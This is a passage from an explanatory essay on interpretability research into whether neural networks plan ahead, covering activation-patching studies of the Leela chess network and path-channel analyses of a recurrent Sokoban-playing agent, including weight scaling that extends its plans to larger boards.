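| All three land on different squares | None |

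The last two rows show that L12H12 is not a general look-ahead mechanism. It also mattered more in puzzles that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, mattered more in those that don't. Leela may still look ahead in the positions in those two rows, because patching one head at a time can miss a computation spread across many heads.

L12H12 responded to similar arrangements of squares when they occurred later in the sequence, for example in moves three to five. This could be evidence that Leela applies a general procedure at different depths, or that it recognises a pattern at different depths. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

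Positions unlike those in the training data might help to distinguish look-ahead from pattern matching. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tests a different chess network, trained by imitation, on four kinds of unfamiliar position, partly to see whether it still makes legal moves. A network could follow the rules without looking ahead, so a test of look-ahead would also need unfamiliar positions in which the right move depends on a later one.

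### A plan for pushing boxes

Researchers have traced a plan in more detail in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The network is recurrent, meaning it keeps some of its activations from one step to the next. It learned from rewards alone, and its designers gave it no program for simulating future moves.

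The network behaves as if it plans. For instance, it solves more levels if it gets extra computing time before its first move. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that complicated heuristics could produce the same behaviour. They therefore count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and those plans influence its actions.

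For each square, their probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes did far better with the network's activations than with only the picture of the board. The predicted pushes usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, and in some levels a path changed after it turned out to be blocked. The group could get the agent to follow a different plan by editing these activations.

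In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the best. Their probe predicted at least 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps in advance, and editing the network's activations changed the agent's moves, so they conclude that the network has a plan and uses it. They found no good evidence of search, but have low confidence in that conclusion.

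They also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, although each step reduces its reward. When they made it wait for six steps first, about 75 per cent of the early circles disappeared. They infer that the circles give the network time to improve its plan.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found the plan without probes. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of activations matching the squares of the board. They identified 59 "path channels", most of which represent movement in one direction. For example, high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box to the right from there.

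To test these labels, the group erased what a set of channels had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute their activations from the current board. The solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent when they did this to the path channels and by 10.5 per cent when they did it to the other 37. Doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered the rate by 41.3 per cent, so the difference doesn't come only from the number of channels.

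The network's weights show that it builds a path one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target, using small grids of weights called kernels. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked path and weaken it so that another can replace it. When the group made these negative activations positive, paths in the channels for distant moves failed to weaken in 85 per cent of the cases tested. In the channels for the next few moves, paths failed to weaken in only 49 per cent of cases, so other processes probably also remove paths there.

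When two paths compete, the one with stronger activation suppresses the other. The shorter path usually wins, but only because it connects the box to the target sooner. In one level, the group started the network with two paths of 13 and 7 squares, each missing its last two squares, and the network chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the longer path and two from the shorter, it chose the shorter. So the network selects between candidate paths, but not by comparing their total lengths.

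### Extending the plan by changing the weights

The network learned on 10-by-10 grids. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its final layers, which accept only that size, and tried it on larger grids. It solved long zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 but failed on those 16 by 16 or larger, however much time it had.

The path-channel account suggests that the network fails on large boards because the activation weakens as the path grows and fades out before the path is complete. A critic could instead take this failure as evidence that the network had only learned patterns that work on small boards. By Popper's rule, the path-channel explanation is an acceptable rescue because it leads to the new prediction that strengthening the weights that carry the path should let the network solve larger levels without further training.

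Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the network's stored activations by 1.2. The network then solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25 and a 40 by 40 version of a dead-end level that it had previously solved only at 20 by 20. The paths in its activations reached further without fading, as the account predicted. If the network had only memorised patterns from small boards, there would be no reason to expect this change to help it solve larger ones.

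The test has some weaknesses. The group reports results for only two level designs, and it tried several ways of changing the weights. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well than scaling all the weights that update the stored activations, although one might expect from the group's account that the path channels would be enough. Larger factors could also cause problems. The main text gives 1.4 as the factor for the 40 by 40 level, but the appendix gives 1.2 and shows the plan getting stuck in a loop at 1.4.

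The group found similar channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random starts. They still can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the plan. The network may therefore combine the procedure they describe with heuristics they haven't identified.

### Finding the right move and playing another

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, report a mixture of this kind in Leela. For each layer, they read off the move the network would choose if its computation stopped there. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer favours the winning move, but the final output favours a different one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solves, using nearly the same filter as Jenner and colleagues.

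An intermediate layer could favour the right move because of a crude preference for checks or captures, which would sometimes pick the solution by luck. About three-quarters of the correct moves in the forgotten puzzles are checks, and a similar share are captures. In one illustrated example, the early layers favour captures and a later one favours checks.

The group therefore repeated the three tests for look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square was again unusually influential, the connection between the two landing squares mattered, and a probe could predict the third move. The interventions had somewhat smaller effects than on solved puzzles. Jenner and colleagues had tested only puzzles that Leela gets right, so this result extends the evidence for look-ahead to some that it gets wrong.

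A bias towards safe play in Leela's last layers seems to override these moves. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68 per cent of them Leela chooses a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network's activations away from safe play, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. This supports the explanation for the errors, but it is weaker evidence of look-ahead, because steering towards aggressive moves could also help a pattern matcher find sacrifices.

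### Stating the range of positions

"Leela looks ahead" and "Leela uses heuristics" could both be true if Leela looks ahead in sharp tactical positions and relies on patterns in quiet ones. The forgotten puzzles show that both could be true even in a single position, because look-ahead and a preference for safe play can both affect the choice of move. A claim about look-ahead should therefore specify whether the network represents later moves, whether they influence its choice or whether they determine it.

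For example, one person might claim that in at least half of the puzzles where the opponent captures a sacrificed piece, patching the third move's landing square lowers the log-odds of Leela's chosen move by at least 1. Another might claim that this happens in fewer than a tenth of them. An experiment on new puzzles could refute either claim. As in the arithmetic dispute, the result wouldn't show what the network does on other inputs.

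None of these chess studies measures how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games. Puzzles are unusual positions, and the filter removed nearly all of them. Researchers could draw positions at random from games and let Leela choose the moves for both sides, one position at a time, to find the continuation it favours. They could then patch the third move's landing square and compare the effect with patching other squares where a piece could land. Leela may have no clear favourite for the third move in many quiet positions, so the researchers would have to decide beforehand how to count those positions.
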